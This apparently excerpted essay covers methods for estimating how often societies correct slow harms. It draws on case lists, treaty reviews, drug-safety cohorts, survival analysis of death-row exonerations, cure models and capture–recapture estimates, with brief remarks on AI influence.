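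Most chapters of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor describe what the agency calls false negatives, cases where somebody gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. The editors and their advisers chose the topics and asked people who had already studied each case at length to write about it. This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, but it produces a list made up largely of mistakes. Of the 34 case studies in the two volumes, the agency counts five that describe precautionary action, including the European ban on hormones in cattle feed.

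A careless reader could infer a correction rate of 100 percent from the Associated Press's list and 15 percent, or five in 34, from the European Environment Agency's. Yet the two lists share some cases. The agency's first volume included the ozone hole and acid rain, and its second added leaded petrol and DDT. These are among the most popular success stories.

Both descriptions are accurate. The experts considered whether the world eventually dealt with ozone depletion, while the agency considered whether governments acted when the first warnings came. Merging the lists would count ozone twice, once as a success and once as a failure, and would still omit every harm that interested neither group, so the sample would not be balanced.

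The agency's critics complained instead that it ignored warnings that turned out to be wrong. The first volume's editors had invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly for the second volume. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they went through books, articles and websites, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

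To count as genuine, a false alarm had to pass two tests. Regulators must have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 passed:

- the American government's decision in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people
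- American restrictions on irradiating food to kill germs
- extra maize planting in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did much less damage than officials expected.

About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the science on another third was still unsettled. The rest were mostly warnings that regulators never acted on, cases where critics had considered only one of several risks, and cases where removing one risk would have created another.

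Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is a poor reason to hold back. Their work weakens the critics' case, since the critics had every reason to offer good examples and most of their examples failed. But their count of four false alarms understates how many warnings are wrong. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false, but it is not among the four because no regulator restricted the vaccine. A correction rate has to exclude all false warnings, whether or not governments acted on them.

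The figure of four in 88 also can't be used as the share of all warnings that are false, because the 88 cases come from writers who were complaining about overreaction, and nobody has a matching list of all the warnings of the period. The claim that false alarms are much rarer than missed warnings has the same weakness, because it compares the results of two different searches. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

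### Seven worries from the 1990s

A list of what people worried about at some past date avoids many of these problems, since it includes harms that were later corrected, harms that continued and harms that never existed. In 2018, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made such a list on Slate Star Codex. It covered seven environmental causes he remembered from school in the 1990s, and he looked up what had happened to each. The table scores his verdicts, dividing a mixed verdict equally among its parts, as he did.

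| Worry | Solved | Alarmism | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and water pollution | 1 | | |
| Acid rain | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Loss of rainforests | | | 1 |
| Endangered species | | ½ | ½ |
| Running out of space for rubbish | | 1 | |
| Running out of oil and metals | | 1 | |
| Whaling | 1 | | |
| Total | 2⅓ | 2⅚ | 1⅚ |

Alarmism is the largest category. Alexander traces the panic over rubbish largely to a barge that carried New York's waste up and down the Atlantic coast in the 1980s, looking for somewhere to unload it. On oil, most forecasters before 2000 had expected production to peak by the time he wrote, but companies learned to extract it from shale. Nobody corrected these harms, because they never arrived. Leaving them out gives a correction rate of

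2⅓ / (2⅓ + 1⅚) = 56 percent.

Small changes to the list change the figure. Alexander left out global warming and ozone depletion, though his introduction treats ozone depletion as a problem that environmentalists fixed. Adding only ozone, as a solved case, raises the rate to 65 percent. Adding only global warming, as a continuing one, lowers it to 45 percent, and adding both gives 54 percent.

These omissions follow from how Alexander chose his cases. He wanted to know what had happened to issues that people no longer talked about. By 2018, Google searches for rainforests had fallen to about 18 percent of their 2004 level, and searches for endangered species to 25 percent. Global warming did not fit, since people were still talking about it, partly because nobody had solved it. Choosing issues that have faded from the news is therefore a little like choosing East Asia in Geddes's example,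 because it selects by something that may correlate with the outcome. Alexander's own results suggest that the correlation is weak, since he thinks people simply stopped paying attention to the rainforests. Someone repeating the exercise could avoid the problem by using a list printed in 1990, such as a pollster's questionnaire or the contents page of a school textbook.

Seven cases would prove little even if the list were perfect. Excluding the cases of alarmism, Alexander's tally contains about four real harms. If four harms were drawn at random and societies had corrected two of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying correction rate would run from about 7 percent to 93 percent, meaning that any rate in that range would fit the result reasonably well. Alexander jokes that adding up his verdicts is hardly acceptable.

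One person also did all the scoring, and others may classify the same harm differently. Alexander called acid rain partly alarmism, whereas Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real risk. Both relied on the same American research programme, which found that most forests were unharmed but that spruce at high altitude had suffered. This disagreement hardly affects the total, because the rate is still 56 percent if acid rain counts as half solved and half continuing, with no alarmism. Whaling matters far more, because scoring it as a continuing harm would cut the rate to 32 percent.

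Counted in whole numbers, five of the seven worries were at least partly real, and societies had fully corrected two of those five. The correction rate is 40 percent if partial corrections count as failures, and 60 percent if acid rain counts as a success.

Some of the verdicts seem too favorable given other evidence. According to The Independent, the worst smog readings in Los Angeles fell from 680 parts per billion in 1955 to 185 in the years before 2022, a drop of 73 percent. Annual American deaths from fine particles fell by about half between 1990 and 2019. Both improvements are large, but neither meets the 80 percent threshold used earlier for ozone, acid rain and leaded petrol. Both figures also cover only the United States, and Alexander himself mentions the smog in Chinese cities.

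Acid rain does meet that threshold on emissions in Europe and the United States, but lakes there have recovered only in part, so a mixed verdict still seems right. For whales, Alexander reports that blue, fin and humpback numbers were growing by between 5 and 10 percent a year after most countries stopped commercial hunting. But he describes a graph of whale populations over time as really depressing, because the recovery is a tiny bump. Whaling therefore counts as solved only if the test is whether the killing has largely stopped, rather than whether whale populations have recovered.

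His other verdicts reflect conditions in 2018. For example, he estimated that the Amazon rainforest would last about 400 years at the current rate of clearing, compared with 200 years at the 1990s rate. Clearing can speed up or slow down within a few years, so anyone using the list today would need to score it again.

### Treaties as attempts at correction

An analyst can also list attempts to correct harms. A treaty enters the record when governments sign it, before anyone knows whether it will work, so a list of treaties should include the failures. In 2022 the public health researchers Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of what treaties achieve. Poirier and Hoffman titled their summary for policymakers *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

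The team looked for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty between more than two countries. Poirier told Nautilus that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, about 82 of which gave enough detail to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties. Because the studies measured things as different as child labour and trade, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). They then averaged the Z-statistics within each policy area.

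Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no statistically significant effect in the intended direction. Some may have done harm. Child labour rose in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

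*International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the researchers' protocol, had already planned comparisons by policy area and strength of enforcement, so they did not find the trade exception by trying groupings until one worked. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, possibly because a country that breaks one risks losing business it values.

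These studies estimate how much a treaty changed a harm compared with what would have happened without it, so their results are not a correction rate. If pollution falls from 100 units to 40 both in countries that signed a treaty and in countries that did not, because cleaner machines became cheap everywhere, then the treaty had no effect, but the harm fell by 60 percent. If pollution instead rises from 100 units to 150 among the signatories and to 200 elsewhere, the treaty may have worked well even though the harm grew by half in the countries that signed it.

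*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* draws the same distinction for smoking, separating whether the world's tobacco treaty reduced smoking from whether the policies it recommends do. Evidence from individual countries shows that many of those policies work, but the countries might have adopted them without a treaty. In that case, the treaty would deserve little of the credit for the fall in smoking.

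An insignificant result can also come from weak evidence. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", which is much milder than their title. A Z-statistic grows with both study size and effect size, so the pooled figures are better evidence of whether treaties have an effect than of how large it is. The average could also be near zero if a few treaties succeeded greatly and many failed, so the review does not contradict the history of the Montreal Protocol.

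Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers may have evaluated the 53 in the review because they were famous, controversial or easy to measure. A list of treaties also includes only problems that several governments had already agreed to act on. The review is therefore more relevant to the prospects of an AI treaty than to the chance that societies would correct a loss of influence by any means. It gives some reason to doubt that a broad agreement without penalties would achieve much, because treaties negotiated among many countries also tended to achieve less.

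### Medicines, withdrawn and approved

Medicines allow a direct comparison between a list of harms chosen by outcome and a list fixed in advance. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched medical databases, textbooks and regulators' websites for every drug that a company or regulator had withdrawn because of suspected side effects. Almost all the withdrawals were between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason, and deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals.

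A drug could enter the list only by being withdrawn, so the correction rate is 100 percent by definition. But only 43 of the 462 drugs, or 9 percent, were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country and presumably stayed on sale in some others. The median delay between the first report of a side effect and the first withdrawal was six years. This median leaves out harmful drugs that are still on sale, even after 30 years, which is a longer delay than for most drugs on the list. It therefore makes the system look faster than it is.

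The list may also contain false alarms. In 71 percent of cases, the best evidence available before the withdrawal came from reports about individual patients, where a coincidence can easily look like a side effect. The list also includes drugs that companies later brought back, some in safer forms.

Downing and colleagues (2017) avoided selection by outcome. They followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010, starting on the day of each drug's approval, when nobody could know which would have safety problems, and ending in February 2017. Fricker, reporting the results for the medical news site ecancer, counts 123 safety events after approval: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and 59 safety announcements. By ten years after approval, about 31 percent of the drugs had had at least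 one such event.

Withdrawal was rare among the 222 drugs, at just over 1 percent of the drugs and 2 percent of the safety events. Someone who had read only the list of 462 might think it was what normally happens to a dangerous drug. Regulators mostly issued a warning and left the drug on sale. A warning is at best a partial correction, but for some drugs it is the right one, because a medicine with serious side effects can still do more good than harm.

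*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* shows a similar pattern in a newer cohort of 52 cancer drugs, which the agency approved under a faster procedure between 2011 and 2020. Thirty-six, or 69 percent, later had at least one safety action, and companies or regulators withdrew two for safety reasons. The 69 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier 31 percent, because it includes routine additions to label warnings and because cancer drugs are more toxic than most.

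Even these cohorts do not yield a correction rate, because they count all drugs and the denominator should be the number of harmful ones. The data show harm only where the regulator responded to it, so a drug that injured people without prompting a warning looks the same as a safe one. The FDA and the manufacturers dealt with 10 percent of the drugs dangerous enough to deserve withdrawal if there were 30 such drugs among the 222, and with all of them if there were only three. Researchers would need a measure of harm that does not depend on the regulator to tell these possibilities apart, such as hospital records for patients on every one of the 222 drugs.

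Anyone who collects slow harms from government archives runs into the same problem, since those archives mostly record harms that officials decided to act on. Medical researchers can at least start from a register of approvals, and could add the hospital records later.

The 222 drugs had also been in use for different lengths of time. By February 2017, a drug approved in early 2001 had been on the market for 16 years, and one approved in late 2010 for just over six. Some newer drugs may have had clean records only because their side effects had not yet been discovered.

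## Allowing for harms that are still running

Slow harms pose the same problem as the newer drugs. When a count ends, some harms have run for a century and others for 15 years, and people may still correct those that are uncorrected.

If scientists first warned about a harm 20 years ago and nobody has corrected it, scoring it as a failure would be premature. Leaded petrol would have been scored as a failure 20 years after the first warnings, but every country eventually stopped using it. Dropping the uncorrected harm from the count is no better, because a count limited to finished cases consists mostly of successes. It also discards what the analyst does know, which is that the harm went 20 years without a correction.

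Statisticians would call a harm that is still running a censored case, meaning that observation ended before the outcome occurred. The term is used mostly in medicine, where a patient who is alive when a trial closes is censored, as is one who moves away halfway through. Nobody knows when these patients will die, but each has survived for a known time, and that time should be included in the estimate of survival time.

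### The yearly chance of correction

Dividing the number of corrections so far by the number of harms underestimates the chance that a harm will ever be corrected. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025) explain in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* that this raw share measures the chance that an event happens while somebody is still watching, which is smaller than the chance that it happens at all. Medical researchers often make this mistake when they report the side effects of drugs.

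The remedy is to work year by year. The yearly chance of correction, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that people correct a harm during a year, given that it was still uncorrected when the year began. An analyst can estimate it from the harms under observation at that point:

yearly chance = (harms corrected during the year) / (harms still uncorrected and under observation).

A censored harm stays in the denominator until observation of it ends. Multiplying the chances of *not* being corrected in each year gives the share of harms still uncorrected after any number of years. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, named after the statisticians who described it in 1958.

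Suppose an analyst follows ten harms, each from its first serious warning. People correct three of them, in years 15, 25 and 40. The other seven are still uncorrected when the analyst stops observing them, in years 20, 30, 30, 50, 50, 60 and 60. The uncorrected share changes only in years when people correct a harm.

| Year | Harms under observation | Corrected | Fraction left uncorrected | Uncorrected share so far |
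|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.90 × 7/8 = 0.7875 |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.7875 × 4/5 = 0.63 |

By year 40, people have corrected an estimated 37 percent of the harms. The raw share is 30 percent, and someone who looked only at corrected harms would report 100 percent. Dropping the three harms whose records end before year 40 gives three in seven, or 43 percent. That figure is too high, because a recent harm stays in the count if people corrected it quickly and drops out if they didn't.

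The extra seven points come from the harms whose observation ended early. Each harm starts with a tenth of the total weight. When observation of one ends at year 20, the method divides its tenth equally among the eight that remain, so the correction in year 25 counts for 11.25 percent instead of 10. The method does the same with the weight of the two harms whose observation ends at year 30, so the correction in year 40 counts for 15.75 percent. In effect, the analyst assumes that the missing harms would have fared like those still under observation.

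This adjustment favours the optimist because it can raise the correction rate above the raw share but never lower it. An optimist can fairly object to a count that treats unfinished cases as failures, and in this example the adjustment adds seven percentage points to the rate. Without any assumption about the three harms that left the count early, the share of the ten corrected by year 40 could be anywhere from 30 percent, if people corrected none of those three in time, to 60 percent, if they corrected all three.

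Ten cases is also a very small sample. One standard method gives the 37 percent figure a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 78 percent. Dudley, Wickham and Coombs (2016), in *An Introduction to Survival Statistics*, pass on the advice that researchers with a small sample should stop estimating once fewer than ten patients remain under observation. By that rule, the analyst should stop after the first correction. The example illustrates the method, but a real study would need far more harms.

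### How many death sentences were wrong

*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) applies this method to American death sentences to estimate how often courts condemn innocent people. False convictions are hard to count because nobody recognises them at the time and most never come to light. The estimate depends heavily on why cases drop out.

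American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between January 1973 and December 2004. Legal proceedings that began before the end of 2004 exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6 percent. But 46 percent of those sentenced were still on death row, many of whom had been there only a year or two, whereas exonerations took about ten years on average. Another 36 percent had left death row for an ordinary prison, usually with a life sentence. States had executed 13 percent, and 4 percent had died in other ways.

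Gross and colleagues chose death sentences because these cases receive unusually close scrutiny. Prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers, and courts review their cases repeatedly. About 95 percent of felony convictions follow a guilty plea, and hardly anyone looks at them again. The researchers suspected that the scrutiny ends when a prisoner leaves death row, so they compared exonerations before and after. Of the 117 exonerations, 107 began while the prisoner was under sentence of death and ten began later. Prisoners who no longer faced execution were about one eighth as likely to be exonerated (95 percent confidence interval, roughly one sixteenth to one quarter).

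They therefore treated each prisoner as censored on leaving death row. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, they estimated that 4.1 percent would have been exonerated within 21.4 years if everyone had stayed under threat of execution (confidence interval 2.8 to 5.2 percent). They regard this as a low estimate of the share who were innocent, since some innocent prisoners fail to clear their names even after two decades of scrutiny.

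Most of the 7,482 people sentenced were presumably guilty, so the correction rate should count only the false sentences. If 4.1 percent were false, that is about 307 sentences, and courts had corrected 117 of them, or roughly 38 percent. Using the interval around the 4.1 percent estimate, the correction rate is between 30 and 56 percent. If 4.1 percent is too low, as Gross and colleagues believe, the correction rate is lower as well.

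The result depends on what would have happened to the prisoners who left death row. Judges and governors who doubt a prisoner's guilt often reduce the sentence to life, so innocent people were probably more common among those moved to ordinary prisons than among those who stayed on death row, and less common among those executed. If the executed prisoners had no chance of exoneration and the resentenced ones had twice the average chance, the estimate rises to 4.4 percent. If neither group had any further chance, it falls to 2.2 percent. The lower figure describes what the legal system achieved while prisoners were on death row, and the higher one describes what it might have achieved if the scrutiny had continued.

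### Known errors and all errors

Eight years earlier, in the Supreme Court case *Kansas v. Marsh*, Justice Antonin Scalia had put the error rate for American felony convictions far lower, at 0.027 percent. Gross and colleagues call this claim silly. They say Scalia treated the known exonerations, nearly all from a small subset of murder and rape cases, as the total number of false convictions, and divided them by convictions for every felony from burglary to tax evasion.

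Scalia's opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw, shows that this criticism is slightly unfair. He was quoting an Oregon prosecutor, Joshua Marquis, who did allow for unknown errors. Marquis started with 340 known exonerations and raised the number to 4,000 to be generous, then divided by 15 million convictions. But he had no evidence for the size of the allowance and could just as easily have made it 40,000.

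The denominator of Marquis's rate is a worse problem. Gross (2006) pointed out in *Souter Passant, Scalia Rampant*, a reply to Scalia, that 96 percent of known exonerations came from rape and murder cases, which made up less than one in 50 felony convictions. Most people convicted of burglary or assault leave prison long before the ten years that an exoneration takes, so almost nobody checks whether they were guilty. Dividing by rape and murder convictions alone would raise the rate to more than 1 percent. Gross also noticed an effect of time, with 2.4 percent of the longest-held half of death-row prisoners having been freed, compared with 1.6 percent of the whole group.

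Scalia also argued from corrected harms in his opinion, writing that an exoneration demonstrates "not the failure of the system but its success". But each exoneration shows only that correction is possible. His objection that some exonerated people were probably guilty was stronger. Gross and colleagues found that if a tenth of the exonerated were guilty, their estimate would fall from 4.1 to 3.7 percent. Counting these people as guilty would hardly change the correction rate of 38 percent, because it would reduce the numbers of corrections and errors in the same proportion.

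The legal scholar Paul Cassell has defended a figure close to Scalia's. Cassell, in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?* (2018), puts the rate for violent crimes in general between 0.016 and 0.062 percent and argues that nobody should extend results from capital cases to ordinary assaults. Gross and colleagues also decline to generalise from death sentences, so the two sides disagree less about capital cases than the numbers suggest. Other published estimates vary enormously. They run from 0.027 to 15 percent, with most between 0.5 and 2 percent, according to Thomas, in *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?*

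Cassell nonetheless agrees with Gross about the effect of scrutiny. He cites Gross's finding that, relative to the number of convictions, exonerations between 1996 and 2004 were 210 times as common for death sentences as for robberies. He doubts that courts make 200 times as many mistakes in capital cases, and thinks much of the difference arises because people look much harder for mistakes in those cases.

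### When people stop looking

The same dependence on scrutiny could bias any correction rate for slow harms. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is sound only if the censored cases resemble those still under observation, so that the date observation ended is unrelated to what happened next. Kaplan and Meier warned in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* that in practice this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny".

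If people still monitor a harm today, it is fairly safe to assume that the end of observation is unrelated to the harm's prospects, because observation ends only when the analyst has to stop. The main risk is that recent harms differ from old ones. Analysts can roughly check for this by calculating separate correction rates for harms that began before and after some date, such as 1960.

The assumption is much less safe when the record ends because people lost interest, as they did with some of the environmental worries of the 1990s. A harm without campaigners, journalists or research grants is much like the imprisonment of someone who has left death row, in that it continues but fewer people are trying to end it.

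Suppose that observation of the three invented harms at years 20, 30 and 30, out of the ten, ended because everyone had stopped paying attention. If their yearly chance of correction then fell to one eighth of the usual figure, as it did for the prisoners, the estimated share corrected by year 40 would drop from 37 to about 31 percent, removing nearly all of the optimist's adjustment. The one eighth comes from a very different setting, and nobody has measured the equivalent for pollution or political decline.

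Attention can also fade because a harm is being corrected. Journalists may stop covering a pollutant, for example, because a law has passed and emissions are falling. The harms that drop out are then the ones closest to correction, so the estimated rate of correction is too low. The prisoners who left death row with reduced sentences were a similar case, since doubts about their guilt had helped to get them out.

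The existing data can't show which of these is happening. *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* explains that medical researchers can never test the assumption on the data they have observed, because the test would require knowing what happened after observation ended. But an analyst of slow harms can often go back and find out. Gross and colleagues could measure the effect of leaving death row only because they had a record of the ten later exonerations. Researchers studying slow harms could similarly use newspaper coverage or research funding to judge when attention faded, keep following each harm afterwards, and estimate separate yearly chances of correction for harms under scrutiny and neglected ones.

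Some harms stop running because correction has become impossible. If pollution kills the last members of a fish species, nobody can save it later. Statisticians call this a competing event and distinguish it from censoring. *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* explains that in censoring, the event has not happened yet and the observer can no longer follow the case. An analyst who treats the extinct species as censored assumes that it could still recover at the same rate as living ones. If the three early departures among the ten harms were losses of this kind, the correct figure for year 40 would be the raw 30 percent.

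### Never, or not yet

Even a perfect record of the past would not show what will happen to the harms still running. Most methods for analysing waiting times rest on the assumption that every case eventually has the event. That is reasonable when the event is death, but some patients never relapse, and some harms may never be corrected.

Medical statisticians have developed models for this situation since the 1940s. They call them cure models, because the patients who never relapse are the cured ones. For slow harms the name is confusing, since the cases that never have the event are the harms that nobody ever corrects. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the basic version as

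*S*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *S*ᵤ(*t*).

For harms, *S*(*t*) is the share still uncorrected after *t* years, *p* is the share that people will eventually correct, and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share of those eventually corrected harms that are still uncorrected after *t* years. Over time, *S*ᵤ(*t*) falls to zero and *S*(*t*) levels off at 1 − *p*, the share that is never corrected.

Estimating that share requires observing harms for longer than the slowest correctable one takes to be corrected. If observation stops sooner, the harms that remain include some that will never be corrected and some that will be corrected later, with no way to tell them apart from the data. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. The curve for patients free of relapse and other bad outcomes became flat, with no new events for more than a year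 before the end. When they cut the same data off after one year, the curve was still falling, with no sign of levelling out. They also describe a study that analysed six cancer trials at an early and a later date. The models' early estimates of average survival could differ substantially from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

The ten invented harms could have come from two very different worlds. In the first, people eventually correct every harm, and the yearly chance of correction is always 0.79 percent, which is three corrections divided by the ten harms' combined 380 years of observation. In the second, 40 percent of harms are never corrected, and the rest have a 2 percent chance of correction each year.

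| Share corrected by | All harms correctable | 40 percent never corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Year 40 | 27% | 33% |
| Year 100 | 55% | 52% |
| Year 300 | 91% | 60% |

The record of the ten harms is only about 1.3 times as probable if all harms are correctable as it is if 40 percent are not, so it gives almost no reason to prefer either view. More harms would help somewhat, but longer observation would help more, because the records expected under the two views look alike for a century and then diverge. As one check, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend dividing the share of correctable cases still uncorrected at the end of observation by the share of all cases still uncorrected. The result should be below 5 percent. If 40 percent of the harms are never corrected, it is 51 percent after 60 years. Getting it below 5 percent would take more than 190 years of observation, and few slow harms have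 records that long.

The Kaplan–Meier curve for the ten harms is flat from year 40 to year 60, but this is weak evidence that people will never correct the remaining 63 percent. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) warns that a level curve does not prove that observation lasted long enough, and that using its height to estimate the share of harms never corrected can overestimate that share. Only four harms were under observation after year 40, and observation of two of those ended at year 50, so 20 years without a correction would be unsurprising whether or not people eventually correct the rest.

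Some corrections come very late. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence and the Death Penalty*, 203 people were exonerated from death row between 1973 and September 2026, and those exonerated in 2024 had waited an average of 38.7 years. The estimate by Gross and colleagues covers only the first 21.4 years, so it leaves out the last 17.3 years of that average wait.

Doctors know from long experience that leukaemia patients who survive five years seldom relapse, so they can judge whether a trial has run long enough. People who study slow harms can't make a comparable judgment, because nobody knows how long a harm can go uncorrected before it becomes permanent.

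### Whether everything is corrected eventually

Harms that are still running cannot refute an optimist's claim that societies eventually correct every slow harm, because the optimist can say that each correction is still to come. The claim is therefore compatible with any number of uncorrected harms, and the corrected ones do little to support it.

Whether the uncorrected share of harms shrinks towards zero also depends on how the yearly chance of correction changes over time. It does shrink towards zero if that chance always stays above some fixed minimum, however small, but it may not if the chance keeps falling. Suppose the chance is 2 percent in the first year and then falls by a twentieth of its value each year, as campaigners retire and the public gets used to the damage. The chance never reaches zero, yet societies correct only about 33 percent of such harms, however long anyone waits.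 Optimists would need evidence that correction efforts don't fade in this way, and the death-row study shows that they can fade sharply.

Taken literally, the claim is false, because some harms become impossible to correct. Gross and colleagues consider it all but certain that several of the 1,320 people executed in the United States since 1977 were innocent. Courts can clear a person's name after death, as British judges did for Derek Bentley, but this does not undo the main harm.

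A milder claim, that societies eventually correct every harm that remains correctable, might still be true, but it wouldn't establish how long correction takes. If each harm had a steady 0.79 percent chance of being corrected each year, societies would eventually correct them all, but only about one in five within 30 years. At that rate, a loss of influence to AI that became irreversible within 30 years would probably never be corrected.

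## Estimating the harms, and the corrections, that nobody noticed

Analysts can allow for a known harm that is still going on, but a harm that nobody noticed is missing from the record entirely. Criminologists have the same problem because offenders try to stay hidden, and they have found ways to estimate how much crime they miss.

### Fraud among Arthur Andersen's clients

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, start from an identity in probability theory:

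share of firms committing fraud = (share of firms committing fraud and caught) / (detection likelihood).

The detection likelihood is the probability that somebody notices an existing harm, in this case a fraud. If investigators catch 3 percent of firms committing fraud and detect one fraud in three, then 9 percent of firms are committing fraud. Researchers can get the share of firms caught from lawsuits and regulators' files. The detection likelihood is much harder to find, because it depends on the frauds that nobody caught.

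The three economists estimated it from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Enron's accounting scandal, which broke in late 2001, cast suspicion on every company Andersen had audited. Those companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar scandals.

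Dyck and colleagues compared 353 large American companies that had used Andersen with 2,404 that had used other auditors. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The managers who started these frauds could not have known that the extra scrutiny was coming, so it could not have deterred them.

The comparison yields a detection likelihood if two assumptions hold. One is that fraud had been equally common in both groups. The other is that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. In that case, any shortfall in the other group consists of frauds that went undetected:

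detection likelihood = (share caught among other firms) / (share caught among former Andersen clients).

The economists assumed that Andersen's clients committed fraud at the same rate as other companies, even though Andersen was Enron's auditor. Consistent with this, Andersen's clients did not do significantly worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000. The economists also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups.

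The ratio ranged from 0.29 for securities frauds that auditors exposed to 0.52 for accounting cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The best estimate, 0.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), combines the frauds that auditors exposed with restatements of company accounts, the two kinds of misconduct that new auditors were best placed to catch. In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large public companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives about 10 percent (interval 7 to 14 percent) committing one, whether or not it came to light. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before any court could rule on intent.

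Dyck and colleagues call the 10 percent a lower bound, because the new scrutiny probably did not expose every fraud. If it exposed only 80 percent of the frauds among former Andersen clients, the likelihood of detection at other companies would be 0.8 × 0.33, or about 0.27, and the share of companies committing fraud would be almost 13 percent. Enron also made people warier of companies that had never used Andersen, which narrowed the gap in detection between the two groups and made ordinary detection look more effective than it was.

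However, the bound assumes that Andersen's clients committed fraud at the same rate as other auditors' clients. If they cheated more, that would explain part of the gap, and 10 percent could be too high. New auditors who wanted to protect themselves may also have demanded restatements that an ordinary auditor would have let pass. And the 10 percent comes from applying a detection likelihood for accounting misconduct to securities fraud in general. The ratio for securities fraud itself, 0.47, gives about 7 percent.

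One of the two measures behind the best estimate is also fragile because it is based on only 21 frauds. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises its detection likelihood from 0.29 to 0.59. The measure based on 168 restatements hardly changes, so the finding that much misconduct goes undetected is more certain than the exact fraction.

### A jump in scrutiny for slow harms

To use this method on slow harms, researchers would need an event that made people look much harder in some places than in others, for reasons unrelated to the amount of harm. Suppose a government can afford to test wells for an industrial solvent in 100 of its 1,000 districts, and picks the 100 by lottery. The tests find long-standing contamination in 30 of them. In the other 900 districts, ordinary inspections and complaints find it in 90, or 10 percent. Ordinary scrutiny therefore detects about a third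 of the contamination. If these 900 districts clean up half of the cases they notice and none of the rest, they correct about 17 percent of all their cases, although the rate calculated from their records would be 50 percent.

Extra scrutiny is seldom random. Governments usually open inquiries where people already suspect something, so the places under scrutiny probably have more harm to find. When a government falls and its secret archives open, scrutiny increases as suddenly as it did after Andersen's collapse, but governments that fall may have done more damage than those that survive. A harm that affects the whole world equally leaves no comparison group.

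Each jump in scrutiny also reveals only the kind of harm investigators were looking for. The likelihood of detecting solvents in well water would be a poor guide to how often people notice that they are losing political influence.

### Two lists that overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then checking how many of a second catch have marks. This is capture–recapture, and it also works with lists. Suppose two historians independently list the slow harms of the same century. One finds 40 and the other finds 30, and 12 harms are on both lists. The second historian has found 12 of the first historian's 40, or 30 percent. If she finds 30 percent of all harms, then her 30 harms are 30 percent of the total, which must be 100:

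total = (first list × second list) / (harms on both) = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 harms, so an estimated 42 are on neither list. If societies corrected 29 of the 58, the correction rate for the listed harms is 50 percent. The rate for the estimated 100 harms is 29 percent if societies corrected none of the other 42, and 71 percent if they corrected all of them. The total is also uncertain because only 12 harms are on both lists. A standard formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 65 to 129 harms. If the total is 129, the correction rate could be anywhere from 22 to 78 percent.

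The method assumes that every harm is equally likely to appear on a given list, and that appearing on one list does not make a harm more likely to appear on the other. Historians violate the second assumption whenever they read each other's work. Suppose there are 100 harms, and the second historian borrows enough entries from the first that their lists share 20 harms instead of 12. The formula then gives a total of 60. Their lists contain 50 different harms between them, so the historians would conclude that they had missed 10 harms instead of the actual 50.

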